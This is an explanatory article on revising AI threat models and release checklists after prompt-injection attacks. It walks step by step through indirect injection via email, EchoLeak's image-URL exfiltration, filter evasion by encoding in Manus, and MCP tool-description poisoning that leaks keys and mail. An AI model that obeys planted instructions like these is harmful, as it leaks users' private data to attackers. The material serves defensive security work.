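# Updating AI threat models and release checklists after new attacks

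## Threat models, release checklists and prompt injection

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, what routes they might use, and what its makers do about each route. Security engineers usually write one while they design a product. A release checklist is used later and lists the conditions a product must meet before launch, with evidence for each. Large software companies have kept both for more than twenty years and now apply them to products built on language models.

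The release checklist depends on the threat model. A product can fully meet a condition such as "every serious threat has a tested defence" and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody put on the list of threats. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user, was an attack of this kind. It got its name in September 2022, and the usual methods of threat modelling gave engineers little help in foreseeing it.

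### Making a threat model

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modeling to four questions, whose wording he refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?", which teams often answer with a diagram. Many people say "building" instead of "working on", but Shostack objects that this invites a team to reopen the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. Answering the second question, "What can go wrong?", produces the list of threats. The third question, "What are we going to do about it?", has four kinds of answer: reduce the risk, remove it, accept it, or pass it to someone else.

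The fourth and last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* says "good enough job" instead, which Shostack thinks is useful for beginners but distracts from the longer view. Taking the longer view means repeatedly checking whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before. An attack that nobody foresaw counts against the team's work, and the team then returns to the second question.

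The usual diagram is a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, builds it from four elements: outside people and systems, processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The article calls these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Its rule is that designers should trust nothing on the less trusted side, since an attacker there can do as he likes.

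For each element the team then looks for threats, often with the help of STRIDE, a set of six categories that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed for all Microsoft products:

- Spoofing: posing as another user or system.
- Tampering: changing data without authority.
- Repudiation: doing something and being able to deny it afterwards.
- Information disclosure: exposing data to people who should not see it.
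- Denial of service: making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that the attacker should not have.

Not every category applies to every element. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, all six apply to processes. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside people and systems, and only tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores.

Hernan and colleagues concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would notice. It also advises teams to question their design's assumptions, such as that every signed-in user means well, and to work out what happens if those assumptions are false.

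### An email assistant and its first threat model

Suppose a company builds an assistant for its staff that reads the user's inbox, searches the company's files and can send email. This assistant is an agent, a language model that takes actions through tools. The software around the model is called a harness. It assembles the model's context (the text it works from), runs its tools and enforces limits on its actions.

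The team draws its diagram. The user and the outside senders of mail are the external parties, the assistant is a process, and the mailbox and the company files are data stores. One trust boundary runs between the internet and the company's mail gateway, another between the user's device and the assistant. Going through the elements with STRIDE, the team arrives at this:

| Part of the system | What can go wrong | What the team does about it |
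|---|---|---|
| User | Someone else signs in as the user (spoofing) | Two-step sign-in |
| User | The user denies having asked for a message that the assistant sent (repudiation) | Log of every request and every sent message |
| Outside sender | A stranger forges a colleague's address (spoofing) | Gateway checks the sending domain |
| Incoming mail | Someone reads or alters mail in transit (information disclosure, tampering) | Encrypted connections |
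| Mailbox | A virus in an attachment corrupts stored mail (tampering) | Scan of every attachment |
| Company files | A search returns a file that the user may not open (information disclosure) | Search runs with the user's own permissions |
| Assistant | A flood of requests stops the service (denial of service) | Limit on requests per user |
| Assistant | A user reaches functions reserved for administrators (elevation of privilege) | Every tool runs with the user's own permissions |

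This is decent work, and each defence is worth having, but the table has no entry for instructions hidden in the text of an incoming email.

### Where release checklists come from

A threat model changes nothing unless somebody checks before launch that the team acted on it. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle is the standard example of how a large company came to require such checks. By Microsoft's account, malicious software spread in the early 2000s along with home computers and the internet. In January 2002 the company announced its Trustworthy Computing programme, and that year it ran "security pushes" that concentrated threat modelling, code review and security testing in a short period late in development. In 2004 it made the lifecycle, which spreads this work across the whole of development, an integral part of how it builds software.

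*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes security criteria for shipping and a Final Security Review, which together amount to a release checklist. The organisation sets the basic criteria, and a product team can add its own. For instance, a team whose product is under heavy attack might require that the new version go for some period without an outsider reporting a vulnerability in it. A central security team, independent of the developers, conducts the review two to six months before the software is complete. The reviewers have one question to answer: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to customers?" They begin with a questionnaire and an interview. They also re-examine bugs that the developers had first flagged as security problems and then dismissed, and for a major version they add penetration testing.

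The review resembles what companies now call a release gate, a point at which a named person or body can stop a launch if a condition is not met. But Lipner and Howard say the review goes beyond pass or fail and is also meant to show top management how well the product will stand up to attack.

Lipner and Howard expected the list of attacks to grow. In their process, reviewers check whether the software withstands newly reported vulnerabilities in similar products, and after release the product team conducts a post-mortem on each reported vulnerability. They write that even software that shipped without a flaw would become vulnerable once somebody discovered a new attack.

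Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, which went through most of the process, than for Windows 2000, which did not, over the first year of each. But Microsoft was counting faults in its own products, much else changed over the period, and Lipner and Howard call firm conclusions premature. The central team agreed that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the process, though they class that judgement as anecdotal. Microsoft still bases its security programme on the lifecycle, with changes for AI in 2026.

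### Direct and indirect prompt injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted some odd results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed a name for what they showed. The attack, as Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explains it, goes like this:

1. A developer writes a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate the following text into French.
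2. The developer's program joins the user's text to the end of the instruction and sends the model the whole as a single string.
3. The user's text is itself an instruction. It directs the model to ignore the directions above and output a taunt.
4. The model outputs the taunt.

Goodside tried a longer instruction that warned the model the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked. Within days, strangers were using the same attack to make a recruitment startup's Twitter bot reveal its instructions and post that it would overthrow the president.

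In this direct form the attacker is the user, and an attacker who can reach only his own session does limited damage. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page, a tool result or an email. With the email assistant the steps are these:

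1. An attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking email. Somewhere in it, perhaps in lettering too faint to see, is a sentence directing the assistant to find the current price list and mail it to an outside address.
2. The next morning the user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
3. The harness fetches the messages and places them in the model's context, beside the developer's instructions and the user's request.
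4. The model takes the planted sentence for something it ought to do. It searches the company files and sends the price list.
5. The user reads a summary of the morning's mail.

The attacker needs only the user's email address and never signs in to anything. Incoming mail is an attack vector here, meaning a route by which an attacker can influence a system, and anyone who can email the company can use it.

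In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described an assistant much like this one, which reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages. They warned that it could forward the planted text to the user's contacts, spreading it like a computer worm. They demonstrated indirect injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on a product in public use, but did not measure how often it would succeed.

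### Why the first threat model missed it

Every defence in the table worked, but the price list still leaked. The sender used his own address, so the gateway let his message through. Nobody altered the message in transit, and it carried no virus. The search ran with the permissions of the user, who is allowed to open the price list. The log records a message sent from the user's account during a session the user had started.

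STRIDE is partly to blame. An incoming email is a data flow, and for data flows STRIDE has the team check for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, none of which happened to the email. Elevation of privilege is a closer match, because Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of it include running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, and in hindsight prompt injection fits that well enough. But they had buffer overruns and similar programming faults in mind. An engineer who checked the assistant for those would find none, because the computer never runs the email as code.

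The failure came from the team's unwritten assumption that the assistant reads emails for information and takes its instructions from elsewhere. This assumption is safe in ordinary software. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system receives conversation and instructions as one stream, in which hostile text can work as a command. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. The assistant's team had put its boundary at the mail gateway and needed another inside the harness, where a stranger's text is combined with the developer's.

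SQL injection, an older attack on databases, exploits a similar confusion. A program builds a database command by joining strings, and an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as a username. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. In his first post, Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that a parameterised version would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models then available.

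In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a cure exists. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

Developers label the text a model receives to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train models to give these sources different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much models rely on these labels to identify the source. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that it could learn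 only the labels' effect on the activations. Then they applied it to a conversation about gardening. For the passages in which the model had reasoned to itself, the probe gave an average probability of 85 per cent that they were the model's reasoning. The average was 83 per cent without any labels and 85 per cent when labels marked the entire conversation as the user's words, because the model was going by how the text sounded.

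The same confusion shows up in attacks. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning, written in the target model's own style, and reached an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of 61 per cent. When they reworded the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the rate fell to 10 per cent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most. The rewording test is better evidence of cause, because the data-leak result is a correlation. The forgery tests used six OpenAI models from 2025, and standard injections without forged reasoning mostly failed in the agent test. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant would obey a planted sentence, but they suggest why labels alone are a weak defence.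 *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

David C concludes that prompt injection will stay a residual risk even after all chosen defences are in place, and that a system which cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. This judgement applies to current models, and researchers are still working on firmer separation between instructions and data. For now, when the assistant's team adds the missing row, it has no equivalent of the parameterised query to write in the third column.

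## Deciding whether an attack is new and how serious it is

The assistant's team now has prompt injection on its list of threats, and it will keep receiving reports of further attacks, most of them described as new. In July 2026 four research teams published four ways of breaking AI agents within ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four to the same flaw. A team that rewrites its threat model for each one wastes most of the effort. But if it files all four under "prompt injection, known", it may overlook an attack that came in through a part of the product nobody had examined.

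### Where reports come from

Many reports come from outside researchers, often through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Meta's bounty for its Muse agent drew more than 630 submissions, of which 64 were valid, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Reviewers therefore had to read and reject about nine in ten. The largest award, $300,000, was for an ordinary authentication flaw unrelated to the model, while a prompt injection earned $90,000. Whoever sorts reports for an AI product therefore needs to know conventional security too.

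Internal red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) is another source. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of the team attacking deployed agents. The team exploited human approval most consistently. Testers wore users down with requests until they approved anything, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked innocent. The post describes frequencies only in words such as "very high", so it is more useful for identifying failures than for estimating how often they occur.

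Monitoring catches attacks on the live product only if the logs record the right information. Microsoft warns that prompt abuse may leave little or no obvious trace, according to Help Net Security's summary of its guidance, *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*. The email assistant's log, for example, omits the text in the model's context, so the team could learn from it that the price list had left the company, but not which email had caused the leak.

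### Five meanings of "new"

When the team receives a report, it helps to identify exactly what is new about the attack, because that determines which record the team has to update.

| What is new | Example with the email assistant | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The planted sentence asks for the price list in Polish instead of English | Test set: add the variant |
| Technique | The attacker encodes the sentence so that a filter fails to recognise it | Test set, and the threat model's entry for the defence that failed |
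| Entry point | The sentence arrives in a calendar invitation | Threat model: add the attack vector and redraw the trust boundary |
| Consequence | The assistant gains a tool for paying invoices, and the old email can now move money | Release conditions: demand more evidence before that tool goes live |
| Broken design assumption | The assistant trusts mail from colleagues, and an attacker takes over a colleague's account | Architecture, and the threat model's list of assumptions |

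One report can belong in several rows. Teams will be tempted to call every attack a new wording of a known one, because adding a test may take an afternoon while changing the architecture may take months.

Meta's response to the $90,000 injection shows what a larger test set can achieve. By imitating messages from Muse's own browsing tool, a malicious web page had tricked the agent into taking actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. As eWEEK notes, nobody outside Meta has validated this, and the company gave no false-positive rate. Even if the result holds, variations on one attack mostly test wording, so detecting them is little evidence that the classifiers would stop a different technique.

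A change to the product may give a known attack new consequences. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes known bugs that sit unexploited in back-end systems for years, until a company makes them reachable by connecting an agent that turns text into actions.

Broken assumptions are easy to miss when the rest of the attack is familiar. Superhuman, a real email assistant, had a flaw much like the one in the worked example. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted instruction made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other sensitive emails to an attacker's Google Form. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, calls it a classic prompt injection, and neither the technique nor the entry point was new. The root cause was a rule that let the assistant load images from a Google domain. Google Forms is on the same domain and stores data sent in such a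 request. The developers had assumed that an allowed domain was safe, and testing with more emails would not have corrected that assumption.

### An encoded email and a poisoned tool

Manus is an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. In October 2026 TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported how researchers at Salt Labs had got past its defences. They began with an email containing a hidden instruction, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the user. From the response they concluded that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

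Salt Labs then looked for something the mechanism would not recognise. After trying other approaches, including a common encoding, they encoded a harmless line of code in a rarely used one and emailed it. Manus decoded the text, apparently only to display it, but the decoding ran the code on the server. The user saw the warning only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and says the attack no longer works.

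Email was already a known entry point, and injections were already known to be able to compromise the machine Manus works on. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* had described one that made the agent open its internal code editor to the internet and give the attacker the address and password. The encoding was a new technique against this particular filter, and it belongs in the test set. More importantly, the design relied on the filter to catch a malicious instruction before anything ran. If the developers only updated the filter to catch this encoding, another obscure one might work next month. Decoding untrusted text where nothing can execute would change the architecture, and it would also protect against encodings that nobody has tried yet. Salt Labs similarly argues that checks on prompts are necessary but not sufficient, and that security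 has to cover what the agent does. Its demonstration ran one harmless statement, so we don't know how far a real attacker could have gone.

The other case concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it. Users typically see a shortened version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a description can also contain other instructions to the model.

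In one experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private access keys and pass them along in a spare field. Cursor followed them after showing the user a confirmation dialog in which the keys weren't visible. In another experiment, the company connected a trustworthy email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's email to the attacker, although the user had named a different recipient. Connecting the malicious tool was enough, because its description changed how Cursor used the trustworthy one.

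Invariant Labs calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, and Willison relates it to the confused deputy, a much older problem in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. But Microsoft's red team classes instructions planted in tool definitions and similar components as a novel failure mode, because the attack surface did not exist until agents began to read such definitions from outside registries. The two positions are compatible because tool poisoning applies an old technique through a new entry point. It also broke an assumption of MCP's security model, that tool descriptions were trustworthy.

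The email assistant's threat model therefore needs a new attack vector and a trust boundary between the harness and every outside tool. Invariant Labs also recommends architectural changes such as showing users each tool's full description, locking the approved version so that nobody can alter it later, and limiting what passes between tools from different suppliers. The company sells security products for agents and recommends its own, and it demonstrated the attack on a single agent without measuring a success rate. But the entry point was real, and Microsoft now describes tool poisoning as a live attack surface and counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

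A supplier may not accept that its assumption has failed. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OX Security disclosed what it considered a flaw at the core of MCP, and that Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that the behaviour was intentional. A team that builds on somebody else's design may therefore have to add the missing defence to its own harness.

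### Setting the severity

The team needs a separate scale for severity because an attack's novelty is a poor guide to its urgency. A reworded version of an old attack can empty a mailbox, while an ingenious new technique may only make the assistant rude.

Microsoft has published one for AI flaws since 2023, when Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced it. In the table that Microsoft uses to sort incoming reports, the class of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and on how much the victim has to do:

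- Critical: the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without any action by the user.
- Important: the attacker can do the same, but only if the user clicks at least once.
- No security class: the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses problems of content separately, and rules them in or out of scope without rating them.

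In the attack where an email stole the price list, the user did nothing but ask for a summary. Microsoft's red team uses "zero-click" for attacks that need nothing from a person beyond starting the agent, and on that reading the flaw is Critical. If the price list had leaked only when the user clicked a link in the summary, the flaw would be Important. If the email had only made the summary give a false bank account for a supplier, the flaw would get no security class, although the false account could cost the company more than the loss of the price list. Microsoft wrote the table for its own products and customers, so another company should check it against the things it most needs to protect.

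The table also does not count extracting a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. But Microsoft's red team found that many of its highest-impact attacks on agents depended on first learning how the system worked, such as which tools it had or what triggered a request for approval. The testers could often learn this just by asking. A scale that rates each flaw in isolation will underrate a flaw that is mainly useful for preparing another attack. Microsoft has a rule for Windows that helps with this. If an attacker can combine a flaw with intended behaviour to achieve something in a higher class, the flaw gets the higher class. A team with an agent could adopt the same rule and rate a leaked list of tools by the worst attack the list makes possible.

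### When a prompt injection gets a CVE number

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a software flaw. It lets suppliers, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign the numbers, and many of these are the suppliers of the affected products.

Several general tests in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) are relevant to prompt injection. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability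 or two, the CNA considers whether each could be fixed independently. If the supplier says its product has a vulnerability, the CNA should agree.

A new wording that gets past the assistant's injection filter falls under the exclusion, so it would not normally receive a number under these rules. Part of the Manus finding probably would receive one, because running email text as code is a fault with a security impact, and the developers could fix it whether or not the filter improved.

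CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record names the affected versions and the versions that fix the flaw. The case fits what the CVE programme's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) while drafting guidance on the subject, which was that most such problems arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves. Developers can release a repaired version of an application, but there is so far no fix for the general tendency of language models to follow planted text.

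A CVE number doesn't indicate severity, because the CVE Program wants every public disclosure that meets its criteria to receive one, however mild the flaw. A flaw without a number can still be serious, and Zafran, a security vendor, argues that AI problems without identifiers take longer to fix after they are discovered. If the assistant's team followed only the CVE lists, it would hear about GitLab's flaw but probably miss most new attack wordings and techniques.

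### Impact, likelihood and the length of the queue

Risk managers have traditionally multiplied the impact of a risk by its likelihood and dealt with the largest products first. Microsoft argues that this fails for AI systems at a massive scale. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million interactions and the product handles two billion interactions a day. Then:

2,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,000 events a day

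A one-in-a-million event that happens 730,000 times a year is still serious if each one leaks somebody's files. Microsoft says that multiplying impact by likelihood creates pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely.

The arithmetic shows that an improbable event can happen every day. It doesn't quite show that multiplying impact by likelihood puts risks in the wrong order, because a large number of users multiplies every risk by the same factor. Much of the misranking comes from the scales people use. Suppose a team scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. A leak of confidential files gets 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, for a total score of 5. A clumsy summary gets 2 and 4, for a total of 8, so the team fixes the summaries first. The leak may do ten thousand times as much damage, but a five-point scale can't represent a difference that large.

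Low likelihood estimates are also less reliable for attacks than for accidents. Accidents may keep happening at about the same rate, but someone who finds an attack that works will reuse it, and others who read about it will copy it. Estimates for prompt injection also vary with what people count. Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, calls indirect injection a very real class of vulnerability but had seen no evidence that it was a routine, large-scale technique in email. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point Research recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. They may both be right, because detections include failed attempts.

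Microsoft instead uses impact to set a failure's priority and likelihood to choose the kind of response. A severe failure gets attention even if it is rare, but people can handle rare failures case by case, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Suppose 4,000 employees each make 20 requests a day to the email assistant, and one request in a million causes a leak. At 80,000 requests a day, a leak would occur about once every twelve or thirteen working days, and a security officer could review each suspicious message before it was sent. If there were 2,000 suspicious messages a day, nobody could review them all, and the harness would have to block them automatically.

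One objection to ranking by impact is that it leaves too many risks at the top. Given the email assistant's tools, nearly every successful injection could end in stolen data, so nearly every report would be Critical. Security teams are already short of time. Participants at a July 2026 forum reported that vulnerabilities had sharply increased their workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* quotes a speaker at the Black Hat security conference as saying, "We cannot treat every vulnerability the same way." She added that security leaders must be ready to persuade their superiors that leaving something unpatched can be an option.

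Microsoft's argument does not address this directly, but the CVE Program's advice for periods when numbers rise quickly offers a possible answer. The program recommends SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which sorts flaws by a few questions instead of one score. The GitLab record, for example, lists the technical impact as "total", but it also lists no known exploitation and an attack that could not be automated. A team with two Critical flaws could reasonably fix this one after a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

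This uses likelihood again, to rank the severe flaws. Microsoft's severity table does something similar. It separates Critical from Important by whether the user has to click, and the company says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. People still disagree about whether a severe but unlikely flaw may ever be fixed after a mild and common one, or left unfixed. The case against waiting is strong for a product on Microsoft's scale. A company with 4,000 users has more discretion, as long as it remembers that its estimate of likelihood may be out of date as soon as somebody publishes the attack.

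Grouping reports by cause also shortens the queue. Twenty emails that steal files using different wordings are separate entries in the test set, but they exploit the same flaw and share one severity rating. If the harness stopped the assistant from emailing any address the user had never written to, most of the twenty would no longer be rated Critical.

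## Revising the threat model after an attack

The assistant's team now knows of two attacks that its table doesn't cover: an email that makes the assistant send out the price list, and an outside tool whose description contains instructions. The theft of the price list got past defences that existing rows still rely on, so the team needs to correct those rows as well as add one for each new attack.

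Microsoft tells teams to review an AI threat model often but doesn't set out how to revise one after an attack. A sensible order follows from the way the parts depend on each other. Every defence rests on assumptions, so the team should know which assumption failed before it changes any defence, and to find that out it needs the whole path of the attack:

1. Reconstruct the path from the attacker's first action to the harm.
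2. Find the assumption in the design that failed.
3. Change every entry that rested on it, whether it concerns an asset, an entry point, a trust boundary, an adversary or a mitigation.
4. Search the rest of the system for the same assumption.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, is a good example here because the researchers who found it published the whole attack path, and others found a similar one in the same product a year later.

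### The path of EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions from their own email, files and chats. Software searches for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, got data out of it anyway by sending an employee one email:

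1. The attacker writes a long email with sections on subjects such as onboarding and leave, and repeats the same instructions in each. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through, because the instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention an AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these subjects. The search picks out the matching section of the email and places it in the context with internal material.
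3. The model follows the instructions. It takes the most sensitive item in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links and images, but the removal step misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image without waiting for a click. It may load images only from an approved list of domains, which would rule out the attacker's own site. The address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and fetches outside pages on request.
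5. The Teams service fetches the attacker's page, using an address that contains the stolen text, and the attacker reads the text in his server's log.

The email also told its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

An investigator who stopped at the planted email would have learned how the instructions got in but missed the half of the path that took data out of the company. Aim's abandoned attempts are also worth recording. One needed the employee to click a link, and another needed him to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. If a team had blocked only the final version, attackers could still have improved these two.

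In this case the researchers reported the complete attack path. A company that discovers only the leak has to work backwards from its logs, which may contain nothing useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of it. Partly for this reason, David C advises developers to consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

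Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Decoder reports that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April and that new problems surfaced in May, but TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the April fix was ready but held back when engineers found more vulnerabilities. According to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025), Microsoft reserved a number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June. Microsoft repaired the service on its own side, so customers had nothing to install, and it told Fortune (2025) that it made the repair before any customer was affected.

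Aim's co-founder thought five months was very long. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* suggests that Microsoft may have needed time to find the right teams for an unfamiliar kind of flaw. This is plausible because the attack passed through an email, a classifier, a chat page, a browser policy and a Teams service, which probably had more than one owner. A threat model that names an owner for each component would shorten that search.

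### Finding the assumption that failed

EchoLeak broke several assumptions at once. The classifier's designers expected injected instructions to look like they were meant for an AI. The link remover depended on links being written in the usual notation, and the list of approved domains was safe only if a Microsoft service would not fetch anything for an outsider.

Microsoft could repair each of these separately, but an attacker could then look for another phrasing, notation or domain. TechSpot reports that Microsoft's first attempts to contain EchoLeak by blocking its pathways failed. A team can look for the underlying assumption by asking whether the attack would have been impossible or only harder if each defense had held. A better classifier would only have made EchoLeak harder, because Aim would have gone back to rewording its email.

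The underlying assumption was that text from outside the company could share a context with internal documents without affecting what happened to them. Ravia calls the failure of this assumption an "LLM scope violation," in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

A team can also trace an attack to a cause too deep for it to fix. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, but a team that builds on someone else's model can't change that. The team needs to find the deepest assumption that it made in its own design and can stop relying on.

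Aim presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack of its kind on a major AI product. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. One of those products was Copilot, which EchoLeak also targeted. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let an email make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, but the assumption had already failed in Copilot a year earlier.

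By then Microsoft clearly knew that email was an attack vector, since it had built a classifier against it. Outsiders can't tell what Microsoft's own threat model contained, but to show EchoLeak in advance a model would have needed these entries:

- An asset: the assembled context, which brings together mail, files and chats that each have their own protection elsewhere.
- An adversary: an outsider with no account who sends an email and waits for an employee to ask a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, define the attacker in this way.
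- A trust boundary: a line inside the context between outside mail and internal documents.
- A data flow: the path from Copilot's answer, through the browser, to any web address. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a team that looked only for tools that send things would have missed this exit.
- A process: each service on the approved list that fetches outside pages, with its own arrow to the internet.

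A data-flow diagram with these additions shows a path from the attacker's email to the attacker's server. With that path on the diagram, STRIDE's check for information disclosure would have helped somewhat.

People who know the EchoLeak flaw well still disagree about whether it crosses a boundary between components. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In the record that GCVE reproduces, Microsoft's score is based on an attacker being able to reach beyond the component that contains the flaw and do some damage to data integrity. The database's score includes neither effect.

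### The assistant's table, row by row

Like Copilot's designers, the email assistant's team had assumed that emails only provide information. The team now checks whether each row of the table depends on that assumption. Only the first row stays unchanged.

| Part of the system | Old entry | What can go wrong | What the team does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone else signs in as the user. Two-step sign-in | As before | As before |
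| User | The user denies having asked for a message. Log of requests and sent messages | The user denies it truthfully, because an email caused the message | Log also records the text in the context, the source of each part, and every tool call |
| Outside sender | A stranger forges a colleague's address. Gateway checks the domain | A stranger writes from his own address, or from a colleague's account that he has taken over | Domain check stays, but the harness treats all mail as untrusted, whoever sent it |
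| Incoming mail | Someone reads or alters mail in transit. Encrypted connections | The text of an email works as an instruction | Encryption stays. A filter quarantines obvious cases, and the limits on the assistant cover those it misses |
| Mailbox | A virus corrupts stored mail. Scan of attachments | A planted email waits until a later question brings it into the context | Scan stays. Stored mail counts as untrusted too |
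| Company files | A search returns a file that the user may not open. User's own permissions | A search returns a file that the user may open but never asked for | Permissions stay. With any email in the context, the search covers only files the user has named |
| Assistant | A flood of requests stops the service. Limit on requests | A planted email makes the assistant forward it to every contact | Limit on messages sent as well |
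| Assistant | A user reaches administrators' functions. User's own permissions | An outsider acts with the user's permissions | Permissions stay. With any email in the context, messages to addresses the user has never written to become drafts, which the user must send |
| Assistant's answer | No entry | Showing an image, or clicking a link, carries data out | Answers appear as plain text |
| Outside tools | No entry | A tool's description contains instructions | An administrator approves the full description, and the harness locks that version |

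The changed log matters most after an incident. The old one would have made an innocent employee look like the thief.

Two defences now block the theft of the price list, and neither depends on recognising the planted sentence. The user asked for a summary and named no file, so the search doesn't return the price list. Even if it did, the outside address is new to the user, so the message would wait as a draft.

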